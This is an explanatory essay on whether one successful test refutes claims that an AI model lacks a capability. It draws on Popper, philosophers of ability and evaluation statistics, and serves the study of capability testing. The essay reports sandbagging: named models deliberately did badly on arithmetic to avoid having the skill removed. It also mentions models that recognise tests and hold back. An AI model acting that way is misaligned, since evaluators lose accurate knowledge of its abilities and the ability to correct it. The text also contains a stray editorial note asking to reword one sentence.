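# Whether one success refutes the claim that an AI system cannot do something

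## Popper's asymmetry and its use in testing AI systems

The falsification asymmetry is the principle in the philosophy of science that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no finite number of agreeing cases proves it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) built an account of scientific method on it. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities now reason similarly. They conclude that a model can write malware if it produces one working piece, but after fifty failures they conclude only that nobody has yet found a way to make it succeed.

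This reasoning matters in practice because regulators and developers increasingly call for such tests before a model's release. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* cites the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading developers. After testing, a developer usually wants to report that the model cannot do something, such as help a novice make a weapon, but the asymmetry seems to mean that tests can never prove this.

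### Swans, ravens and perpetual motion

The principle comes from Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934. In the opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper remarks that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan refutes that conclusion by a deduction called modus tollens: if all swans are white, then this one is white; it isn't; so not all swans are white. Popper writes that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements", where a singular statement is a report about one particular case.

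Popper also sorted statements by their form. A strictly universal statement, such as "no swan is black", covers every place and time. A strictly existential statement, such as "there is a black swan", is true if at least one such thing exists anywhere. Each of these examples is the negation of the other, so finding a black swan on a river in Australia refutes the universal statement and verifies the existential one. A fruitless search of every lake in Europe cannot verify that no swan is black or refute the claim that a black one exists, because the bird may be on water that nobody searched. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable" because observation can settle each of them in only one direction.

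On Popper's account, scientific laws work as prohibitions. He restated the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one such machine would refute the law.

Popper's asymmetry applies only to claims that cover an unlimited number of cases. A person could verify "Every swan on this pond this morning is white" by checking each swan, even though the sentence has a universal form. Popper called this numerical universality and treated such statements as singular.

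No observation can refute an isolated existential statement such as "there is a black swan", and Popper classed such statements as non-empirical. They become useful when researchers can use a theory to work out where to look. Popper recalled that chemists searched in vain for the element with atomic number 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from atomic theory. Unlike the bare claim that the element exists, those predictions could have been refuted.

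### How AI evaluators took it over

In tests of an AI model, the test conditions vary from one observation to the next, as individual swans do in the earlier example. Test conditions are everything around the model, including the prompt, tools, hints, number of attempts and any human help. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, lists prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and scaffolds (software wrapped around a model that gives it memory, tools or feedback) as things that substantially change performance. Elicitation is the effort to find test conditions that bring out a model's best performance.

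A demonstration is a single observed success at a task. A capability is what a system can do reliably under stated conditions. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "capabilities" less strictly, for what models can do "when pushed to the limit", in contrast to propensities, the tendencies that models show by default. An inability claim is the claim that a system cannot do a given thing, either under stated conditions or under any conditions.

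Evaluators tend to read "the model cannot do X" in the widest sense, to mean that no prompt, set of tools or number of attempts will ever get the model to do X. This claim has the same form as "no swan is black", so a single success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. According to CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, evaluations can definitively confirm that a model has a capability but "cannot conclusively prove the absence of concerning capabilities or behaviors". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly treats a completed task as establishing a lower bound on what the system can do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that, in current practice, evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot.

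There is good empirical reason to distrust failures. CeSIA recalls that GPT-4 seemed unable to play Minecraft until the Voyager project gave it suitable scaffolding in 2023. Trivial changes in how a prompt lays out its examples have shifted measured performance by up to 76 percent, and relabelling answer options from letters to numbers can move accuracy by about five percentage points. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) points out that a benchmark score cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that misread what the user wanted, or from one whose safety training suppresses the answer. Some models have also held back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In a controlled 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that high scores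 would lead the developers to remove the skill.

A failure can have many causes, and inability is only one of them. But an evaluator who explains away every failure ends up with a claim that no test can refute. "The model could do X if someone found the right prompt" can't be refuted by any number of failed prompts, just as "there is a black swan" can't be refuted by any number of empty lakes. The evaluator can avoid this, as the chemists did, by making a claim specific enough to test. "Fine-tuning on fifty worked solutions will lift the success rate above one half" is also a claim about hidden capability, but an evaluator can run the fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and find that the claim is wrong.

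### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the evaluators' reasoning goes like this:

1. "The model cannot do X" means that the model does X under no test conditions whatever.
2. In this test, the model did X.
3. So the claim that the model cannot do X is false. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If it is false that a model cannot do X, the model has the capability to do X.
5. So the model has the capability to do X. (From 3 and 4.)
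6. Evaluators can try only finitely many test conditions, and failure under those is compatible with success under others.
7. So no number of failures shows that the model lacks the capability. (From 1, 4 and 6.)

Popper's logic supports the refutation in line 3 and the impossibility of proof in line 7, but not the step in line 4 from "the model did it" to "the model can do it reliably". Evaluators seldom state this step. It is close to true by definition in Grey and Segerie's usage, but false as a general rule under the stricter meaning of capability. Most philosophers who have formally analyzed ability would want more than one success before attributing an ability.

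The word "cannot" in line 1 can also be read in more than one way. People deciding whether to release a model usually want to know whether, say, a determined amateur with a month and an ordinary budget could get X out of it. They rarely need to know whether it would fail under every conceivable prompt. The claim that such an amateur could not get X is bounded, which makes it closer to the claim about the swans on the pond, so repeated failure in thorough tests within those bounds is some evidence for it. A success refutes the claim only if it also happened within those bounds.

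Kalamang has roughly a hundred speakers and is very unlikely to have been in any major model's training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind put a grammar book and a dictionary of the language into the prompt of their Gemini model, and Gemini then translated from Kalamang. CeSIA fairly presents this as a capability surprise. The demonstration refutes the claim that Gemini cannot translate Kalamang under any conditions, but not the claim that it cannot do so without the books.

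### What a test takes for granted

"In this test, the model did X" usually contains a judgement, even though it looks like a bare observation. The general problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that we often can't test a theory in isolation, because the prediction follows only from the theory together with many auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie with the theory or with any of those assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives human error and inaccurate instruments as examples of possible faults.

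For an AI test the auxiliary assumptions include at least these: that the scoring was right, that the model had not memorised the answer, and that no one supplied the key step. Call the inability claim H, the three assumptions A, B and C, and a recorded success S. The prediction is

(H and A and B and C) → not S.

S occurs, so by modus tollens at least one of H, A, B and C is false. The logic does not show that H is the false one. Popper accepted this and wrote that such an inference falsifies the whole system used to make the prediction, including the starting conditions.

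Each assumption could fail. A grader that searches the output for the words "all tests passed" will reward a program that merely prints them. The essay *The limits of black box evaluations* illustrates the problem of memory with a thought experiment in which a look-up table tests positive for dangerous biological capabilities. Because the table only stores answers, it could not show those capabilities outside the evaluation. Real models are not look-up tables, but they can behave almost like one on particular questions, and researchers sometimes explain away an impressive score by finding a shortcut in the test items.

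Help with the key step is the hardest to rule out. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that could add and that learned to multiply from a prompt explaining exhaustively how to build multiplication out of additions. They regard it as an open question whether the prompt revealed a capability or created one. They also regard as open the related problem of how to divide credit between a model and the tools or checking programs around it. They suggest borrowing from game theory, which has several formulas for dividing a group's achievement among its members, but they don't say which would suit.

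A defender of H still needs more than an assumption to blame, since anybody can protect any claim that way. Popper's rule, in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, an anthology's reprint of the relevant passages, is that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable if it makes the theory easier to test. Nineteenth-century astronomers met this rule when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling at it, worked out where the planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. The explanation that a model had memorised the answer can also meet the rule, because it implies that the success will vanish on a new problem of the same kind and difficulty, which an evaluator can write. Calling the success a fluke, with nothing further to check, does not meet the rule.

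Conclusions drawn from failures also depend on auxiliary assumptions, chiefly that the elicitation was good enough. I think the asymmetry keeps much of its practical force despite Duhem and Quine's objection. To trust a success, evaluators have to check a fairly short list of things about one recorded event.

To conclude from a failure that an AI system cannot do a task, testers have to rule out every better prompt and scaffold that someone might still invent. Successes and failures therefore differ in how much work they take to check, and that work can vary a lot from case to case.

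### Stray observations and reproducible effects

Popper was more cautious about refutation than the swan example suggests. He wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since people can always call the results unreliable. In the English edition, he complained that readers constantly took him to believe the opposite. Section 22 of the book separates falsifiability, a matter of logical form, from falsification, the decision to treat a theory as refuted. A contradicting observation is necessary but not enough for that decision, because "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He held that scientists should take a theory as falsified "only if we discover a reproducible effect which refutes the theory".

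He had a case from physics in mind. The Michelson experiment, which looked for the earth's motion through a supposed ether, had given a negative result, and Dayton Miller had helped to reproduce it. But between 1921 and 1926, Miller got a positive result at Mount Wilson. Later tests were negative, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error. The evaluators' argument does not allow for a run of failures overturning a success, as happened here.

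The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often an effect must recur. Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur even once. He required that others be able to test the report. If someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, for example, other people can go and look. If the birds have since died, people can consult witnesses and documents instead.

An AI evaluator can save a transcript or a working program, which others can examine, like the ravens in the zoo, even if the model never produces another. This addresses the worry that the observer made a mistake, but checking whether the success was an accident requires running the test again. Whether an accident matters depends on the purpose. Popper wanted laws that would support predictions, and an isolated accident is no use for that, but it can be enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit and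 can discard the failed attempts.

### Claims about rates

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. Many claims that a model cannot do something are therefore claims about rates, for example that it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. One success in a thousand attempts does not contradict that claim, because an evaluator should expect about one if the true rate is just under the limit.

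Popper devoted much of chapter 8 to this difficulty, which he saw as a threat to his whole approach. If the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads half the time, and it keeps landing heads on every toss, people will give the hypothesis up, he said, but no finite run of tosses strictly contradicts it. A very long run of heads is extremely improbable under the hypothesis but still possible. Probability statements are therefore not falsifiable as a matter of logic, and no run of results can verify them either.

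Physicists still use probability hypotheses, and reject some of them. Popper argued that they follow a rule of method: they neglect extreme improbabilities and never explain a reproducible regularity as a series of accidents. The rule permits odd results but forbids "the predictable and reproducible occurrence of systematic deviations". In a footnote to the English edition, he held that a rule of this kind makes probability hypotheses falsifiable after all.

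Under this rule, a single success in a model's first ten attempts is evidence against the claim that its success rate is one in a thousand, but does not refute it. If the success recurs whenever someone uses the same prompt, the claim is refuted. Cases between these two require statistics from repeated tests, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recast the claim that a model cannot do something as a hypothesis test with a stated safety threshold.

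### Absent, partly present, robustly present

Inferring a capability from one success assumes that a model either has the capability or lacks it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a capability is completely absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. They add that the field has no agreed definition of capability with which to test any of these claims. If the auxiliary assumptions hold, one success refutes complete absence, but it does not establish whether the capability is partially or robustly present.

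One of their proposed definitions expresses a capability as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f behaves approximately like the function g over the set of inputs A. For addition, g is correct addition, and A might be all whole numbers or only those below a thousand. One correct sum shows that f matches g on one input. Claiming that the capability is robustly present means claiming that f matches g across all of A, including inputs nobody tried.

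The claim that an AI system has a robust skill is a claim about nearly every case, so failures, rather than successes, can refute it. Researchers already use this reasoning when they publish surprising mistakes to show that a celebrated skill is not robust. Because the claim allows a few exceptions, a single mistake may not be enough to refute it, but a systematic pattern of mistakes is.

Another proposal defines a model's abilities by its internal circuits. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active when the model is asked a question. A right answer is then only indirect evidence that the model can add, because a shortcut could have produced it, and a wrong answer does not show that the circuit is missing.

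In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 was significantly less accurate on one counting task when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. The correct counts refute the claim that GPT-4 could not count at all, while the drop in accuracy is evidence against the claim that it counted robustly.

---

The second sentence in the last paragraph of "What a test takes for granted" has a drafting error that needs correcting before the text is used. It should read: "Even so, the asymmetry keeps much of its practical force after Duhem and Quine."

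## Whether one lucky dart throw shows an ability

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny said the player can't repeat the throw because he lacks the ability to hit the bullseye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, Kenny was attacking the view that being able to do something is a kind of possibility. On that view, anyone who does something is able to do it, because whatever happens is possible. The darts player seems to be an exception. The fourth line of the evaluators' argument relies on the same inference, from the fact that a model did X once to the conclusion that it has the capability to do X.

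### Why a success seems to settle it

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, David Boylan uses the name Success for the principle that if someone does something, they can do it. J. L. Austin had defended this principle in the 1950s with the example of a golfer who sinks a putt. Austin wrote that, at least in ordinary English, the golfer's ability to sink it "follows merely from the premise that he does it".

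Boylan adds two observations in favour of Success. After a fluke, the player can say "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it", and it is hard to disagree. And the sentence "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. If "can't" rules out "will", then a hit refutes "can't", and evaluators use a successful test in the same way. In standard logic, the claim that "can't" rules out "will" is equivalent to Success, so anyone who accepts it seems committed to Success as well.

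Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" seems to mean that hitting it is within the speaker's control, and a fluke does not show control. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a claim of ability as a kind of hypothetical guarantee about what will happen if the person tries. Their example is Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Her parent needs a bullseye to win a game, and Susie offers to take the turn, saying "I can hit the bullseye on this throw". Nothing about her arm or the room makes a bullseye impossible, so she would be right if "can" only meant "possibly will", but most people don't think she is.

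### The player who always hits the board

Boylan turns the intuition about control into an argument against Success. A bad player often hits the bottom half of the board when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom, but never misses the board entirely. The player is about to throw. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

1. The player will hit the top half or will hit the bottom half. (Premise)
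2. If the player will hit the top half, the player can hit the top half. (Success)
3. If the player will hit the bottom half, the player can hit the bottom half. (Success)
4. So the player can hit the top half or can hit the bottom half. (From 1, 2 and 3.)

The conclusion seems wrong, because this player can't hit either half at will. Line 1 is part of the story and the step to line 4 is ordinary reasoning by cases, so Boylan concludes that the mistake is in Success.

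The result is stranger if the board is divided into a million numbered regions. The dart is sure to land in one of them. If success implies ability, then there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw, which would be hard to believe even of a professional. Kenny had made a similar point with a pack of cards. When asked for a card that was either red or black, he could pick one out, but he could not do so when asked for a red one, or for a black one.

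A language model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options is in the same position. It is sure to pick one of the options, and one of them is correct, but nobody would say before the test that it can pick the correct one.

### Why a past fluke still counts

Boylan rejects Success but keeps both observations that made it attractive. The explanation relies on Aristotle's idea that the past is settled while the future is open. If a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight at sea tomorrow, then "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is arguably neither true nor false yet. Boylan treats claims of ability similarly. "S can do X" is true if some action open to S settles that S does X. It is false if every action open to S settles that S does not do X, and indeterminate otherwise.

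Boylan illustrates this with three darts players. Alice has mastered a shot that always hits the bullseye, so "Alice can hit the bullseye" is true. Carol misses the board whatever she tries, so the same claim about Carol is false. Some of Billy's shots are certain to miss and the rest might hit or miss, so the claim about Billy is indeterminate.

"Can't" is therefore true only of players like Carol, who won't hit the bullseye. This explains why "I can't, but I will" sounds absurd. The Success principle fails because players like Billy may be about to hit the bullseye when it is not yet true that they can.

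Once Billy's dart is in the bullseye, the outcome is settled. He made one of the throws available to him, and it hit. So it is now true that he was able to hit the bullseye on that throw, even though his skill hasn't changed.

Applied to AI tests, this account separates lines 3 and 4, which the evaluators conflate. One success shows that the model is not like Carol, which is the refutation in line 3. It does not show whether the model is like Alice or like Billy. In line 4, the evaluators in effect assume that every player who isn't like Carol is like Alice.

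### Mandelkern's defence of the fluke

Matthew Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, came to the opposite conclusion from Boylan. Mandelkern finds the idea that ability requires control appealing, but argues that people's judgments of probability count against it.

Suppose that Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw at 3 pm. Mandelkern thinks it is natural to say there is a 0.1 percent chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because everyone already knows that Susie has no control over where the dart goes.

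Perhaps people hear the question as "What is the chance that she *will* hit it?" Mandelkern tests this by supposing that there is only a 50 percent chance that Susie throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye drops to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1 percent. So the two questions differ, and the answer to the one about ability matches a conditional probability:

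P(S can do X) = P(S does X, given that S tries).

Mandelkern offers this equation as a default that holds in ordinary cases. It fits an analysis, going back to David Hume, that says "S can do X" means roughly that S would do X if S tried.

The same figures support Success, in a version limited to people who try and succeed. If one statement entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. The chance that Susie tries and succeeds is 0.05 percent and the chance that she can is 0.1 percent, which is consistent with trying and succeeding entailing being able. Mandelkern rightly calls this argument indirect, since one statement can be more probable than another without following from it.

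Mandelkern replies to Kenny's card example in the same way. If Alice is about to draw from a shuffled pack and hopes for red, the chance that she can draw a red card seems to be one half. If the claim that she can were false, as Kenny held, that chance would be zero. Mandelkern concludes that nobody should assert "Alice can draw a red card" beforehand because nobody knows whether it is true. The same reasoning applies to whether Boylan's player can hit the top half of the board.

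The evidence is fairly thin, consisting of Mandelkern's own intuitions, some informal polling, and the judgments of speakers of Hindi and French, whose grammar separates "was able to" from "did" more clearly than English does. Mandelkern also reports a problem case for the refined Humean analysis that the three co-authors had proposed, on which S can do X if there is some available action that would lead to X if S tried it. In this case, someone wants to draw a club from either of two packs of cards without looking. Intuitively, the chance that they can do so is 1/4. But if drawing from each pack counts as a separate action, the analysis gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, because it is enough that either draw would produce a club. Mandelkern suspects that people are misjudging the probability here, but the argument itself depends on such judgments.

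In another of Mandelkern's examples, Louise may buy a lottery ticket with any number from 1 to 1,000. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that she can win is one in a thousand. If buying each numbered ticket is a separate option, she certainly can win, because one of those tickets will win and she is free to buy it. An evaluator who counts every possible prompt as an option treats the model like Louise in the second case. Some prompt would get almost any chatbot to output almost anything, even if the prompt had to dictate the output word for word.

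Mandelkern and colleagues had partly guarded against this in their earlier paper. They argued that whether an action counts as available depends partly on whether the agent knows that it is a way of getting the result, though speakers sometimes set that knowledge aside. Similarly, "the model can do X" may mean either that a working prompt exists or that somebody could find one.

### One throw and the game of darts

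Boylan and Mandelkern argue about specific ability, the ability to do something on a particular occasion, such as this throw. General ability is the ability to do a kind of thing, such as hitting bullseyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability at that moment.

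The two sides hardly differ on general ability. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that doing something once does not show that a person can do it in general, and adds that general ability very plausibly does involve control. Kenny's remark that the darts player can't repeat the throw suggests that he had general ability in mind. If so, a defender of Success can accept his verdict.

Romy Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, illustrates the contrast with someone who jumps a fence on purpose. The jump proves that the person was able to jump the fence at that moment, even if it was a stroke of luck that will never happen again, but it does not prove a general ability to jump such fences. Jaster also quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. Her claim means more than that she once did so by a fluke.

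A single failure proves just as little about general ability. A swimmer with a cramp can still swim in the general sense, and a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. So the contrast evaluators draw between successes and failures is much weaker for general ability than it was for swans.

Claims of dangerous capability are nearly always about general ability. When a developer holds back a model because it can write malware, the developer is worried about what the model would do next month, for other users and against other targets. Someone investigating an attack might instead ask whether the model was able to write a certain file on a certain day, and logs showing that it did would settle the question. The dispute over Success therefore matters to the investigator but hardly at all to the developer.

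### Degrees, thresholds and easy lighters

Jaster also objects to treating ability as something a person either has or lacks. Abilities vary in achievement, meaning how good the performance is, and in reliability, meaning how often or in how wide a range of circumstances it succeeds. People usually judge archers by reliability and pianists by achievement. They judge weather forecasters by both, since precise forecasts are of little use if they are usually wrong.

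How much skill counts as being able to do something depends on the context. Someone who has driven once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a car needs moving across an empty car park, and "I can't drive" when it needs moving across a crowded city. The two statements don't conflict, because the driver is applying different standards to the same skill. Two evaluators may likewise disagree about whether a model can write malware, if one has in mind a crude program that runs on an unprotected machine and the other a program that gets past a bank's defences.

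Jaster's own theory is that S has an ability to do X if S does X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to. The relevant situations share certain facts with the actual one, and speakers vary which facts they hold fixed. If they hold everything fixed, only the actual situation is left, so the proportion is zero or one, and the lucky jump proves an ability of the most specific kind. As they hold fewer facts fixed, more situations become relevant, and the jump is only one case among many.

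One of Jaster's examples resembles an AI test with helpful tools. A child who can't work most lighters holds a firecracker and a lighter that happens to be extremely easy to use. With this lighter, the child has the specific ability to light the firecracker but lacks the general ability, which would have to extend to ordinary lighters. Similarly, a model's success with custom tools is good evidence of what it can do with those tools. How far this evidence applies to other users depends on whether they can get the same tools.

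### Harding and Sharadin's model of random tokens

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this literature to machine learning. They start from a deliberately naive procedure, in which one gives the model a single task under one set of conditions and concludes that it has the capability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. They think any adequate account must avoid three mistakes in this procedure.

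Treating one success as proof of an ability ignores *reliability*. To show why reliability matters, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that disregards its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with equal chances for each. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model could, including a correct proof or a working virus. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a given text of 100 tokens about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Even if its output happened to be indistinguishable from an expert's, they would still say that UNIFORM has almost no abilities.

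The procedure also conflates competence with performance. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may get one wrong in a dim room and still have the skill. Similarly, a language model's results can change with the prompt or with how text is split into tokens, and on one set of abstract puzzles a different split improved them significantly. Harding and Sharadin hold that such changes affect how well a model displays a capability but leave the capability itself unchanged.

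The third requirement is *non-coincidence*, and even reliable success can fail to meet it. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised their labels, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin describe a real example of each. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers traced much of the score to three simple rules of thumb, such as judging that one follows from the other when they share enough words. BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote so that these rules would give the wrong answer.

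Harding and Sharadin adapt the Humean analysis. Roughly, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, rather than at something else that happens to give the same result.

Researchers test whether a correct answer reflects an ability by changing the input. If the model has the ability, its answer should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" The answer is correct, but the model could also give it if a user had told it to say 57 whatever the question, or to pick a random number between 50 and 60. If the question becomes "What is 23 + 44?", a model that is adding should answer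 67, while a model following either of those instructions should still answer 57 or some other number between 50 and 60.

| What the prompt contains | Answer after changing 23 to 24 | Answer after writing "plus" for "+" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 58 | 57 |
| An order to answer 57, then the sum | 57 | 57 |
| An order to pick a random number between 50 and 60, then the sum | A new random number | A new random number |

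Only the first row fits a model that is adding. Changing the numbers reveals whether the model was following an instruction to answer 57. Rewording the question usually reveals a random answer, but that answer will be 57 again about one time in ten, so an evaluator should try several rewordings.

The test has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin concede. In a translation task, almost any change to the input changes the task. It is often unclear how much a question must be reworded to ensure that the model isn't answering from memory. No test of behaviour can tell apart two processes that always give the same output, so researchers may have to look inside the model. The test also suits short answers better than long ones, because a model that can write a certain program will seldom write it in the same words twice.

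Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure uses this test as a filter. The evaluator poses many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards every output that does not count as an attempt, and checks how often the rest succeed. Refusals therefore don't count as failures. Harding and Sharadin suggest that safety training usually leaves a model's harmful capabilities intact but makes the model less likely to try. They also warn against drawing conclusions when only a narrow range of tasks passes the filter.

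### What would contradict "the model cannot do X"

Harding and Sharadin's analysis makes the logical form of a capability claim fairly clear. Let B stand for a set of test conditions, and let Rel(M, X, B) mean that the model M reliably succeeds under B on the tasks that make up X, when it tries. Then:

M can do X ⇔ there is some B such that Rel(M, X, B).

M cannot do X ⇔ for every B, not Rel(M, X, B).

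Suppose that "reliably" means on at least a share r of attempts. One success under some conditions shows that the share there is above zero. It may still be above or below r, so the success contradicts neither claim. It does contradict a third claim:

M never does X ⇔ for every B, no attempt succeeds.

In line 1 of their argument, the evaluators defined "the model cannot do X" as this third claim. On Harding and Sharadin's account, "cannot" is weaker than "never", so a model might do X once without being able to do it, just as Kenny's darts player hit the bullseye without having the ability to. The success is still some evidence of the ability. The less likely a model without the ability would be to succeed, the stronger that evidence is.

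To refute the claim that a model cannot do something, an evaluator has to find one set of conditions under which the model succeeds reliably, which is close to what Popper meant by a reproducible effect. One counterexample is still enough, but it has to be a pattern of successes. Failures under some conditions don't prove the claim, because the model might succeed under others. Harding and Sharadin's own procedure has this problem, because its last step declares a model unable after the evaluator has tried only several sets of conditions.

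Reliability here means success across different tasks of the same kind, so repeating one task can't establish it. If a model adds 23 and 34 correctly a thousand times, the result is reproducible, but the model may be unable to do any other sum. Some capabilities involve only one task, such as giving the recipe for a particular poison. For those, repeating the test is enough to rule out luck.

The conditions that matter also depend on who will use the model and how. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to a deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce them, but the filtered product would lack that ability. A success by the model without the filter would then refute a claim about the model but not a claim about the product, as long as the filter works and nobody steals the model.

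Harding and Sharadin make one exception to their demand for reliability. For some harms, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation. They conclude that the threshold for reliability, r, depends on the capability. If r is so low that any success meets it, "cannot" means "never", and one success refutes the claim that the model cannot do something.

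Non-coincidence also matters less for harms like these, because a recipe for a nerve agent is as dangerous when the model has memorised it as when the model works it out. Similarly, Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had already seen.

But the threshold can't sensibly be a bare possibility of success, because UNIFORM would then count as able to do everything. The threshold should depend largely on whether a single output does harm by itself. One hateful message can hurt the person who reads it, but one correct recipe among thousands of wrong ones is dangerous only to the extent that somebody can tell which is correct. Anyone who could find the recipe in UNIFORM's output would have to know it already.

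## How much one harmful answer weighs against 520 safe ones

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence, such as one success on a test, with the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If models with some capability pass a test three times as often as models without it, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the capability.

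The ratio multiplies the odds that the model has the capability. Someone who gives the model one chance in five of having it starts at odds of 1 to 4. After the pass, a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. A more suspicious colleague would start and end with different odds, but the two could still agree on how much the pass should change them.

### When a failure counts for more than a success

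Let q₁ be the chance that a model with the capability succeeds on one attempt, and q₀ the chance that a model without it does. The chance q₀ is rarely zero, because a model can guess, or remember the answer, or profit from a scoring mistake. Then:

- a success multiplies the odds of the capability by q₁ / q₀
- a failure multiplies them by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

On a hard test where q₁ is 0.3 and q₀ is 0.01, a success multiplies the odds by 30, and a failure multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. A success is much stronger evidence, as the evaluators suppose, but a failure is still evidence. Ten independent failures divide the odds by about 32, which roughly cancels one success.

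If the testers give hints that raise q₁ to 0.9 and q₀ to 0.6, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The failure is then the stronger evidence, because dividing the odds by 4 changes them more than multiplying them by 1.5. In general, when q₁ is larger than q₀, a success outweighs a failure if the two chances add up to less than 1, and the reverse holds if they add up to more.

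Popper's deduction is the limiting case. If q₀ were exactly zero, one success would make the odds infinite and refute the inability claim, whatever anyone believed beforehand. One failure would also refute the capability claim if q₁ were 1. Evaluators who trust successes and discount failures are in effect assuming that q₀ is close to zero and q₁ is well short of 1. This is often true of hard tests, but evaluators have to check it for each one.

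The weight of a test result depends on how much its probability differs between unsafe and safe models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. In Kaur's example, a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts, all answered safely, to lower the odds as much. If the campaign would also succeed against 90 percent of safe models, its result does not help testers tell whether a model is safe. The percentages are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a published attack success rate means little without the rate on acceptable models.

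Both q₁ and q₀ are hard to estimate, q₀ more so. To estimate q₁, testers need what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model that certainly has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the capability in them. Even with a good control, the measured q₁ will be too high for a model that recognises the test and holds back, and that model's failures will be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than the formula implies.

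### A clean benchmark and one harmful answer

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model will comply. Kaur asks what it would show if a model answered all 520 safely, and what it would show if the model gave one harmful answer. The calculation compares two hypotheses about the share of prompts that draw harm. On the riskier hypothesis the share is p. On the safer one it is half of p, because a reduction of 50 percent is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The odds of the riskier hypothesis are multiplied as follows:

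- clean result: [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰
- one harmful answer: 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹

The second formula includes a 2 because each prompt is twice as likely to produce a harmful answer under the riskier hypothesis. The rest of the formula accounts for the 519 safe answers that came with the harmful one.

If p is 0.1 percent, 520 safe answers have a ratio of 0.77, and 519 safe answers plus a harmful one have a ratio of 1.54. Someone who began at even odds would then give the riskier hypothesis a probability of about 44 percent in the first case and about 61 percent in the second. Neither result is strong evidence. The harmful answer refutes neither hypothesis, since both allow for some harm, and it can at most double the odds.

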